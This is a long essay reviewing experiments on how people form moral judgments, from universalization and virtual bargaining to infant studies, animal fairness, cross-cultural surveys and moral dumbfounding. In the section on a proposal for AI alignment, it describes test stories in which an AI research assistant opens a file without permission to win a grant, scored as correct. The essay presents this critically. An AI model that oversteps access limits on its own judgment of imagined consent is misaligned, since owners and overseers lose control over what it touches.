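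Participants in the main experiment judged a case in which twenty people are fishing on a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. The fish will be safe if fewer than three people use it and will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's act is equally harmless in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everyone was.

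Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. Levine and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which all the others wanted the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment, and did not know that the hook could endanger the fish. John's act was accepted by 51% of participants when more than five users would have destroyed the fish population, and by 93% when the population would have survived any number of users. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour cannot explain the difference.

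The model uses this idea to calculate the probability that someone finds John's act acceptable. Let *L* be how much worse off the group would be if everyone interested in the hook used it. The probability is 1/(1 + *e*^(*aL* + *b*)), where *a* is how strongly the loss affects judgment and *b* is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Suppose *L* is 0 when nobody else is interested and 1 when the fish would die out. With *a* = 1.4 and *b* = −1.15, the probability is 76% when *L* is 0 and 44% when *L* is 1.

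That match proves nothing, because two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages. Levine and colleagues ran a harder test, in which each participant judged six versions with between 0 and 19 other people interested. For some participants the danger began at four users and for others at ten. Acceptance fell most steeply around the danger point in both groups, and a single pair of values for *a* and *b* fitted both sets of answers closely. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their own idealised losses with other participants' estimates of how bad each outcome would be, with the Akaike information criterion falling from 621 to 609 (lower is better).

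However, Levine and colleagues fitted the model only to the 27% of participants whose answers varied with the number of people interested. Another 55% accepted John's act every time, and 18% rejected it every time. The researchers had already excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing comprehension questions. Universalization therefore describes the judgments of a minority well, and the researchers do not claim that it is the main way people judge.

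The minority's answers could also be explained more simply, by an objection to free riding. When the others want the hook but hold back, John can use it safely only because of their restraint, so he is taking advantage of them. He isn't taking advantage of anyone if nobody else wants the hook or if the fish are in no danger. Participants who object to free riding would therefore give the same pattern of answers without imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. Asked which explanations were convincing when everyone was interested, 86% chose "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", but 56% also chose unfairness.

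Kohlberg thought that people could reason in this way only at his highest stage, usually after philosophical training. Levine and colleagues tested children aged 4 to 11 with simpler stories, including one about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to accept this when no other child wanted a rock. But about 79% of those who heard both kinds of story gave the same answer to each. Of the rest, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

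### Bargaining with someone who is absent

When a rule does exist, people may ask whether those it protects would agree to an exception. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, call this virtual bargaining. Participants read that a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. Property rules forbid this, but if the neighbour would accept $5,000 to put up with a blue house and the stranger is offering $1 million, Hank and the neighbour could easily make a deal.

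The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and the ten kinds of damage ranged from a mailbox painted blue to a demolished house. A separate group estimated how much compensation someone would demand for each kind of damage. As the model predicts, participants were more willing to accept the damage when the stranger offered more and less willing when the estimated compensation was higher. A strict rule against damaging property cannot explain this. But someone who compares total gains with total losses would show the same pattern, so the researchers also asked how much Hank owed the neighbour. Many participants said half the money, and others suggested roughly enough to make up for the damage.

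Another version separated bargaining from a general wish to do good. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, and had read about Carol, whose house someone else had painted by mistake. About 42% said Hank should take the money and give some to Steve alone, and another 42% said he should refuse. Nobody said he should give money to Carol alone, and fewer than 2% wanted him to give it to charity, which would probably have done the most good.

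This is good evidence against the idea that participants were adding up benefits, but some may just have applied the familiar rule that people should pay for damage they cause. That rule explains why Hank owes Steve and not Carol, but not why he should pay Steve's or the neighbour's share of a windfall far larger than the damage. Nor does it explain the result of a further study, in which participants chose the option of painting the house and sharing the money more often when the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than when he was unreasonable and would probably refuse.

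Many people gave no sign of bargaining. In the experiment with ten kinds of damage, 59.7% rejected every case they saw. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may have thought the neighbour would be outraged, or may have valued reliable rules so highly that no deal was worth an exception. That is possible, but if refusing every offer can also count as bargaining, supporting the model requires independent evidence of what these people imagined.

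### Rules as stand-ins for agreements

Negotiating everything with everyone is impossible, and even imagining a negotiation takes effort. In *Resource rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people therefore use easier methods that usually lead to much the same result. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, describes two kinds of method. In the first, people model the situation by simulating a bargain, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or weighing costs and benefits. In the second, they reuse an earlier solution by following a rule or precedent. A rule such as "leave other people's property alone" then stands in for the agreement that owners would usually reach. This theory is about how people find agreements, and Baumard and André's evolutionary account can explain why they would aim at them.

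Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer one mathematical formulation of the choice between methods. An ideal agreement maximises the Nash product of everyone's gains. A person with limited time should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

For example, suppose Hank and his neighbour would each gain 4 units from a deal in an exceptional case, so the product of their gains is 16. Following the property rule gains them nothing and takes almost no effort. Simulating a bargain takes effort equivalent to 3 units and finds the deal if there is one. If the chance that the case is exceptional is *p*, simulation is worth 16*p* − 3, so Hank should simulate only if *p* is above 3/16, or about 19%.

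The formula is flawed because its answer depends on the units. If we halve the unit, each gain becomes 8 and the cost becomes 6. The product is then 64, and the threshold falls to 6/64, or about 9%, although the situation hasn't changed. The costs would have to be in the same units as the product, not the individual gains. Hank also needs some idea of *p* before he starts, and if he had to work out the bargain to get it, the rule would save him no effort. People presumably estimate *p* from cues such as how strange the case is and how much is at stake.

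Sacrificial dilemmas are harder for this theory to explain than Hank's case. The man on the side track in Switch and the man on the bridge would both refuse to die for the five. If all six had to agree before knowing who would be in which position, each would face a 1 in 6 chance of dying with the sacrifice and a 5 in 6 chance without it, so they should accept it in both stories. Neither kind of bargain explains why people accept the sacrifice in Switch but reject it on the bridge. A contractualist can say that people are following a rule against battery that usually matches what they would agree to, but then the rule explains the difference, as it does in Mikhail's theory.

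### The proposal for AI systems

Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose between rules and simulated bargaining in the same way. They tested the idea on four language models available in 2025, using 240 stories about AI agents. In one story, an AI research assistant can't reach the owner of a file it has no permission to open, but reading the file could win its director's group a $1 million grant. The researchers classed this as a hard case, in which breaking the rule would benefit everyone. In the easy cases, the rule-breaker would gain little and someone else could lose a great deal.

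The models were told to apply rules, simulate a bargain, choose between these methods, or simply answer. Applying rules used little computation and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulated bargaining was nearly always correct but used the most computation. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The test shows that instructions can steer a model's reasoning and save computation. It is much weaker evidence that the bargaining models judged better, because the researchers defined the correct answer as the one that produces mutual benefit, and the bargaining instructions told the models to look for that. In every hard case, the correct answer was to break the rule. A fairer test would include cases that look like exceptions but are not, such as when the file's owner has a private reason to refuse. An assistant that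 can justify breaking a rule by imagining the owner's consent may be more dangerous than one that follows the rule too strictly.

### What the accounts imply about control

If Mikhail is right, people have little direct control over their moral intuitions. Someone can read about double effect and decide to reject it, but the unconscious rule may keep producing the same reaction, just as a linguist cannot choose to hear an ungrammatical sentence as correct. The person can still override that reaction. Rules that most people can state, such as the one about acts and omissions, should be easier to criticise, but people who can state a rule may still be unable to stop applying it.

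On Nichols's account, people can revise a rule, though more by meeting new examples than by inspecting it. In the calculation above, four examples made the narrow rule 39 times as likely as the wide one, but a single reliable example in which letting harm happen counts as a violation would exclude the narrow rule. Real learners allow for mistakes, so they would probably need several such examples. Parents and teachers may therefore influence a child's later intuitions by choosing which cases to discuss.

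Contractualist accounts leave the most room for control, because people who know what agreement a rule stands in for can work it out again when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and consent to the noise, there is no longer a reason to enforce the ban that night. But people can also deceive themselves about what others would agree to. Hank, for example, has a strong incentive to believe that his neighbour would like a blue house.

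But people who can recalculate a rule may not do so, and the old intuition may remain even if they do. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that judgments based on stored rules persist and keep their influence, so mental capacity alone does not determine which method people use. The experiments on Hank and the fishing hook cannot settle this, because they recorded verdicts on unfamiliar cases and did not test whether working out an agreement changed people's intuitions afterwards.

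## Evidence from infants, other animals and different societies

A trait is inborn if it develops without being learned. Mikhail's theory of moral grammar and the idea that selection favoured moral judgment itself are true only if part of the capacity for moral judgment is inborn. Prinz thinks general learning and ordinary emotions are enough to explain moral judgment. Infants are useful for testing these claims because they have had little time to learn. Other animals may share traits that humans inherited from a common ancestor. Societies teach their children different things, so a judgment common to all of them may not depend on what any one society teaches.

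### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known infant experiment comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes another shape pushed the climber up, and in others a third shape pushed it down. The infants could then reach for the helper or the hinderer. Of the 16 ten-month-olds, 14 chose the helper, as did all 12 six-month-olds. Infants had no such preference when the climber was a lifeless object, so they were not just attracted to upward pushing.

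In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, the three psychologists argued that these choices share a crucial feature with moral judgments, because the infants were unaffected bystanders. The similarity is real, but an infant can reach for one character without thinking that the other did wrong, just as an adult may prefer a cheerful waiter to a gloomy one without blaming the gloomy one.

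Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, doubted that the infants were evaluating anyone. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and they proposed that infants liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, after the hinderer's push, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants need to see what the climber wants. In her new experiments, infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber gazed towards the top of the hill, not on the bouncing.

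That reply explains one failure, but there were others. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat a related experiment, in which 75% of 9-month-olds had preferred a puppet that helped to open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

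The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and kept 567 for the analysis. About 49% chose the helper, compared with 93% in the 2007 experiment. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither 2024 result differed reliably from chance. Around 300 infants saw the social version, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a true preference much above 55% is unlikely with this procedure.

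The consortium used videos where the original team had used live puppets, and it excluded nearly half of the infants it tested. Its result may therefore not apply to other procedures, but that doesn't make the original sample of 28 more convincing. Hamlin co-authored the replication. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

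### Five-day-old babies

Hamlin still supports the idea that morality has an inborn basis, and her best recent evidence comes from much younger children. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues showed 5-day-olds two looping videos side by side and measured how long they looked at each. In one, a grey ball appeared to try to move up a slope, and another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Eighteen newborns looked at the helping video for an average of 45.6 seconds and the hindering video for 30.1 seconds. Another 18 saw the same pushes applied to a ball that never moved by itself, and their looking times did not differ reliably between the two videos.

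The team repeated the social version with 18 more newborns and got nearly the same result, 45.2 seconds against 28.2. They could not repeat the control because the lead researcher moved to another university and lost access to newborns. In each experiment, 14 of the 18 babies who saw the social version looked longer at the helping. Fourteen is the smallest number out of 18 that passes the usual test of statistical significance, so this result also needs a larger replication.

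A further experiment makes a moral interpretation less likely. Newborns saw one ball either approach another or move away from it, and again 14 of 18 looked longer at the approach. Geraci and colleagues describe approaching as clearly non-moral, yet it attracted about as much extra attention as helping did. Newborns may just like to watch things that move towards or along with each other. The researchers also cite work suggesting that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience avoid an aggressor. If both birds and babies can tell friendly movement from hostile movement, that ability is probably only an ingredient of morality. Prinz could accept this, since he grants that people have inborn social emotions.

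It is also puzzling that a preference would appear at five days but be undetectable at six months. In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, Hamlin describes a proposed "innate moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life. Looking and reaching are different measures, and a baby might notice helping without wanting to touch the helper. Hamlin discussed how to reconcile the two results in *Moral kombat* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. But if the newborns' looking reflects only attention, it is weak evidence about whether they approve of helping.

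### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys object to unequal rewards. Two monkeys in neighbouring cages each gave an experimenter a token in exchange for food. When both received cucumber, they usually accepted it. When one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused the cucumber or threw it back. The main analysis included only five monkeys, all female. Other teams later tried similar tests, and *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (2019) lists positive reports for macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

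A monkey that refuses cucumber may be comparing its food with its neighbour's, or it may be disappointed because it saw a grape and did not get it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers use trials in which the monkey can see the better food but no other animal receives it, for instance because the experimenter puts it in an empty cage. If monkeys object to inequality, they should refuse cucumber more often when a neighbour gets the grape than when no other animal does.

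Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals of 18 species. They found that animals refused more often when they could see better food, but whether another animal received that food made no detectable difference. By these estimates, an animal that refuses 30% of rewards when it can see better food that nobody gets would also refuse 30% when a neighbour gets that food, with a margin of error from about 22% to 38%.

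This is good evidence that the refusals come mostly from disappointment. It is less conclusive for capuchins, because the comparison included only 30 of them. The same calculation for capuchins gives a rise from 30% to about 37%, which could be chance. Ritov and colleagues also left out dogs, because most experiments on dogs measure how often the animal obeys a command before giving up. Those experiments have often found an effect. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) has since reported a positive result for another ape.

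Even a clear positive result in other animals would show only part of what people mean by fairness. A monkey that throws back its cucumber is objecting to its own treatment, but people also object when a stranger cheats another stranger. A negative result would not show that human fairness is learned, since selection could have produced it after our ancestors separated from those of other apes. Ritov and colleagues suggest that humans came to depend on their partners more than other species do. They report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid receiving less than someone else. That fits an inborn disposition, but four-year-olds have also had time to learn a good deal about sharing.

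### What societies praise

The main evidence that people everywhere value cooperation is still Curry and colleagues' survey of 60 societies. They found 962 passages in which people judged one of the seven kinds of cooperation, and people judged it good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear others. Even there, respect for possession may have given way to bravery, another of the seven kinds.

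Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Oliver Curry extended the survey to another 196 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each kind of cooperation and had a computer count those words in accounts of the societies' morality. Most of the seven values appeared in most societies, and the counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier coding by hand. But word counts are a cruder measure than hand coding, because a passage about a chief who confiscates his rivals' land will contain many words for property whether or not anyone thinks he acted wrongly.

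In both surveys, researchers looked for values they had listed in advance. The results show that cooperative values are widespread, but not what share of a society's rules has nothing to do with cooperation. A coder looking for loyalty and fair division would pass over a rule against whistling at night. The side-taking hypothesis predicts that useless rules are common, so a fair comparison would need a list of all the rules in each society.

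### Trolleys around the world

Dilemma surveys test finer distinctions. Awad and colleagues' survey of 42 countries found that people across countries ranked Switch and Footbridge in the same order, but were less willing to sacrifice someone where relational mobility was low, that is, where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners. The researchers suggest that people in these countries are more careful not to seem untrustworthy. This fits the idea that moral judgments advertise a person's value as a partner. However, a supporter of partner choice might just as easily have predicted the opposite, since people compete harder for partners who are free to leave.

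In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) gave different versions of the stories to 27,502 people in 45 countries. The versions varied whether the man used personal force and whether he intended the victim's death as a means. Personal force increased disapproval in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In Western countries, it had a larger effect when the harm was also a means, as Greene had found in the United States. Elsewhere, the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive.

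These samples are large, but most participants had internet access and could read a questionnaire, and many had similar schooling. Small-scale societies are a harder test. In *Mayan morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser read dilemmas to rural Tseltal speakers in Mexico. Their participants judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but unlike a more educated Mayan group, they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. The result comes from only one community. If other researchers confirm it, it would support Mikhail by suggesting that people learn the distinction between acts and omissions, while the one between means and side effects depends less on learning.

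### Accidents and intentions

Most people in industrial societies judge an accidental harm much less severely than a deliberate one. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016) tested how general this is. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues told 322 people in ten societies stories about theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The person in the story acted deliberately in some versions and by accident or mistake in others.

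Intentions made some difference everywhere, but the size of the difference varied greatly. It was large in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village and smallest on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Intentions also generally counted for less in the poisoning stories than in the theft stories. This makes sense if a community cares most about preventing a disaster, because poisoned water is just as dangerous when the poisoning was an accident.

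Yasawans can think about intentions, although many Pacific societies discourage speculation about what is in other people's minds. Rita McNamara and colleagues' *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019) found that Yasawans normally judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first had them think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. The ability to use intentions in moral judgment therefore seems to be widely shared, while local custom affects how much people use it. A moral grammar with local settings would lead us to expect this, but we would also see it if children applied a general ability to understand other minds in the way their elders did.

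### Why universal does not mean inborn

A rule against theft may be universal without being innate. People everywhere carry water in containers, and nobody thinks there is a gene for it. They all need water and can't hold much in their hands, so each society invents containers or copies them from its neighbours. Similarly, people who depend on stored food or tools will quarrel constantly unless they agree on who may use what, and a society that never finds such a rule may not survive long enough to be studied.

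Children everywhere also have some experiences in common, such as depending on adults, getting hurt, and finding that others become angry when they hit someone. Cushman and Crockett's revision of the dual-process account uses such experiences to explain the aversion to pushing in Footbridge. The effect of personal force in Bago's survey could therefore be universal because these experiences are, even if no one inherits the aversion itself.

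Finding a moral rule in every society is stronger evidence that the rule is inborn if it would be unlikely to appear everywhere through learning. To take invented numbers, suppose an inborn rule has a 95% chance of appearing in every society. If the rule is so useful that a learned version would have an 80% chance, finding it everywhere favours the inborn explanation by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2. If the rule has no obvious use and a learned version would have a 1% chance, the factor is 95. For the same reason, the distinction between means and side effects is potentially better evidence for an inborn rule than the condemnation of theft, even though the condemnation of theft is much better documented.

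Societies are also not independent of one another. Neighbours copy customs, and related peoples inherit them from common ancestors, so 256 societies may provide far fewer separate tests. Moral differences between societies do not refute an inborn capacity either. Cosmides and colleagues expect the same evolved systems to produce different judgments when food depends on luck than when it depends on effort.

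### How the evolutionary accounts fare

The evidence from societies fits the cooperation account best, at least as a description of what people value. It is weaker evidence that selection produced moral judgment, because Prinz also expects societies to adopt rules that keep them stable. Young children who refuse unequal shares provide some support for the bargaining account. But if Ritov and colleagues are right about animals, that account also has to explain why animals that cooperate with unrelated partners seem to do so without a comparable reaction. Dominance may determine who gets what among these animals, as it would between two people who could not leave each other.

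The side-taking hypothesis predicts that rules vary from place to place, which is consistent with how differently people weigh intentions. Bystanders who need to agree on a culprit may also find it easier to agree about a broken leg than about a hidden motive. But this doesn't explain why people in Los Angeles give motives so much weight, unless courts and other institutions help them agree on those too. None of these studies involved bystanders choosing sides in a real dispute, so they hardly test the hypothesis.

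The infant evidence fits the by-product account somewhat better than it did a few years ago. Its supporters then had to explain how babies could evaluate strangers before they could speak, but now they have the much easier task of explaining why newborns look longer at some moving shapes than at others.

### Observations that would settle it

Researchers cannot ethically raise children without moral instruction, but they could compare children whose elders teach them different things. For example, they could follow children on Yasawa and in Los Angeles from the age of three, ask them about accidents and failed attempts, and record how the adults around them talk about blame. If the youngest children in both places gave intentions the same weight, and the Yasawans moved towards their elders' judgments only later, that would be strong evidence of an inborn starting point that culture then changes.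 If the children differed as soon as they could answer, and the differences matched what each child had heard, learning would be the better explanation.

An inborn starting point could still be a by-product, for instance of a general tendency to track what others are trying to do. To show that selection favoured moral judgment itself, researchers would need to find that people learn moral rules in a way that general learning can't explain. They could teach children in several societies two unfamiliar, equally difficult rules, one about sharing and one about using a tool. Adults would show the same displeasure at every mistake, and nobody would show the children how bystanders should react. If the children then condemned strangers who broke the sharing rule and sided against them in a quarrel, but did not do this for the tool rule, Prinz's general learning and borrowed emotions would not be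 enough to explain the difference. If they treated both rules alike, there would be little reason to think that people had evolved a way of learning specific to morality.

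## Experiments on whether reasoning produces moral judgments

Adults may reach particular moral judgments by reasoning, whatever part of moral judgment they inherit. If reasoning regularly produces moral judgments, people should tend to give up a judgment they can no longer support, and they should judge differently when they can't think properly. Some experimenters test the first prediction by taking away a person's reasons and seeing whether the person keeps the judgment. Others test the second by making reasoning easier or harder and seeing whether the judgment changes.

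### Julie and Mark

The best-known attempt to take away people's reasons for a moral judgment uses a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France who decide one night to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told this story to students at the University of Virginia and asked whether the act was wrong. An interviewer then played devil's advocate, and could point to the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding, or reply that nobody had been hurt if a student predicted harm to the pair. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the 31 students approved of the act at first and 32% did at the end, a net change of about four people. Many of the others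 eventually said that they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but just knew it was.

Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought a flash of revulsion had produced the judgment, so people kept it after they ran out of reasons. But some of the 68% who still condemned the act may not have been dumbfounded. They may have had reasons that the interviewer refused to accept.

### Whether people believe the story

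Royzman and colleagues suspected that people don't believe the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them. People who expect harm have an ordinary reason to condemn the act, even if they are told it caused none.

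The researchers then interviewed another 28 students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their minds, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 later said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm was possible.

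This is good evidence that an interview can make people look dumbfounded when they are not. It isn't conclusive, because the students were explaining their own behaviour afterwards, and Haidt thinks people do this badly.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues set stricter criteria for dumbfounding. A person had to believe that Julie and Mark's act was harmless, hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone is harmed, and condemn the act anyway. Of 53 students, 14 met the first two conditions, and 4 of those 14 condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, and another decided that harmless acts could be wrong. A third said he had only been describing what most people think. The fourth kept his judgment and could not, or would not, resolve the contradiction.

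Of the other 39 students, about 32 (82%) condemned the act, compared with 29% of the 14 who had neither of these reasons to condemn it. A rationalist would expect this difference. However, the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, so some may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that a person who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to condemn the act. This is a fair answer to the claim that people condemn the act for no reason, but it doesn't show whether the reason produced the judgment.

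### Endorsing a reason and being guided by it

In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that Royzman and colleagues excluded too many people, because agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire does not show that the principle guided the judgment. In an example like theirs, a man refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, he replies "Exactly!", endorsing a reason that had nothing to do with his decision. They add that the follow-up interviews pushed the four students to appear consistent, so social pressure may have removed cases of dumbfounding as well as created them.

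McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they endorsed a principle and had also mentioned it when asked to explain their verdict in their own words. In three online studies, participants read counterarguments and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounded.

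| Study | Dumbfounded, all participants | After excluding anyone who endorsed a principle | After excluding only those who both endorsed and mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 2 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 3 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Their best evidence comes from the people who saw nothing wrong with the act. In the largest study, 66 of these 125 people had endorsed a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn it, so endorsing a principle is a poor guide to how someone will judge. Even by the original strict criteria, 9 people in that study were dumbfounded, so the single case in Royzman's much smaller sample was probably not a fluke.

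McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply the principle about harm elsewhere, by asking whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. In the second study, only one participant endorsed the principle, mentioned it and applied it consistently. This test is too strict because boxers train, agree to rules and have a referee. A person can also reasonably accept the risk of a broken nose but object to the risk of damaging family relationships. The researchers acknowledge that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

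Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon, at least when people answer a questionnaire rather than an interviewer. In each study, more participants said they could give a reason than said they could not.

### The risk of harm

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, just as most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home without harming anyone. The pair did not know beforehand that everything would turn out well. If people object to the risk, telling them that no harm occurred does not answer the objection.

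In their version, the researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins so that fewer people would give the most severe rating. The more likely participants thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it, with a correlation of 0.64. In a further experiment with 636 people, some participants read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as a holiday in Switzerland. Those who read about harm judged the cousins more harshly (5.04 versus 4.57 on a seven-point scale). A story about a woman who eats flesh from a corpse gave a similar result.

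Stanley and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so the result shows that thinking about risk can make a judgment harsher. But the effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also supplied the reasons, and Haidt has always accepted that other people's arguments can change a judgment. He could also argue that picturing an accidental pregnancy makes the act seem more upsetting as well as riskier.

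Their correlations don't show that reasons matter more than feelings either. In five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both, disgust was more closely related to condemnation than perceived risk was. In the story about the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for perceived risk. By contrast, Royzman and colleagues, using a different measure of disgust, had found that disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they took into account whether people thought the relationship would suffer. Some of the difference may arise because people also call an act "disgusting" when they mean only that they strongly disapprove of it.

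### Brain scans, brain damage and reaction times

Greene's dual-process account is more specific than rationalism. It predicts that reasoning will push people towards consequentialist verdicts. Early evidence came from a 2001 study in which Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. Regions associated with emotion were more active for "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge than for "impersonal" ones such as Switch. A 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approve of more sacrifices.

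Neither study tested reasoning directly. A scan shows brain activity during a judgment but not which activity caused the verdict, and most brain regions have more than one function. The patients provide better evidence about causes, but they had mainly lost an emotional response. Their judgments suggest that emotion makes people less likely to approve of the push, but don't show that those who approve reached their verdict by reasoning.

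In 2008, Greene and colleagues ran a cognitive load experiment in which 82 participants judged moral dilemmas while watching for particular digits, a second task that used up some of their attention. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) reports that the extra task slowed consequentialist judgments by about three-quarters of a second and had no significant effect on the speed of deontological ones. It did not change how often people made each kind of judgment.

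The delay suggests that people do something effortful before giving a consequentialist judgment. They might be comparing the numbers of deaths, or they might have already decided and be overcoming a reluctance to say so. Since they gave the same judgments when they had less attention to spare, the experiment is only weak evidence that reasoning determined them.

### Sixty-eight studies together

Many researchers have since tried to change the moral judgments themselves. Rehren's (2024) meta-analysis, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 of these studies, with 14,003 participants. The researchers used four methods. In cognitive load studies, they gave people a second task. In ego depletion studies, they tired or stressed people beforehand, for example by keeping them awake. In induction studies, they asked people to think carefully or trust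 their gut, or prompted reflection indirectly with puzzles. In time restriction studies, they hurried people or made them wait before answering.

The studies used different scales, so Rehren converted their results to a common measure called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, with a small correction for sample size. Suppose people who deliberate rate a sacrifice at 4.09 out of 7 on average and people under time pressure rate it at 4.00. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *g* is 0.09/1.5, or 0.06. A positive *g* means that more reasoning went with more consequentialist judgments, as Greene's account predicts.

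The combined estimate was also 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and a *p*-value of 0.057. If reasoning made no difference on average, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 6% of the time. That is just above the 5% threshold researchers conventionally use for statistical significance.

A result that misses the threshold does not show that the effect is zero, and the interval includes effects up to about 0.12. If people's willingness to accept a sacrifice follows a bell curve, and the half above the midpoint normally approve, a *g* of 0.06 would raise approval to about 52% and a *g* of 0.12 to about 55%. Most single experiments could not reliably detect effects this small. A study with 100 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a *g* of 0.4, but detecting 0.06 equally reliably would take about 4,400 people per group. The studies averaged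 about 200 participants, which may be why some appeared to support Greene and others did not.

| Analysis | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only personal dilemmas | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only personal dilemmas on which people disagree | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Several methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Successful manipulation checks | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
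| Corrected for publication bias (trim-and-fill) | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Corrected for publication bias (PET-PEESE) | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

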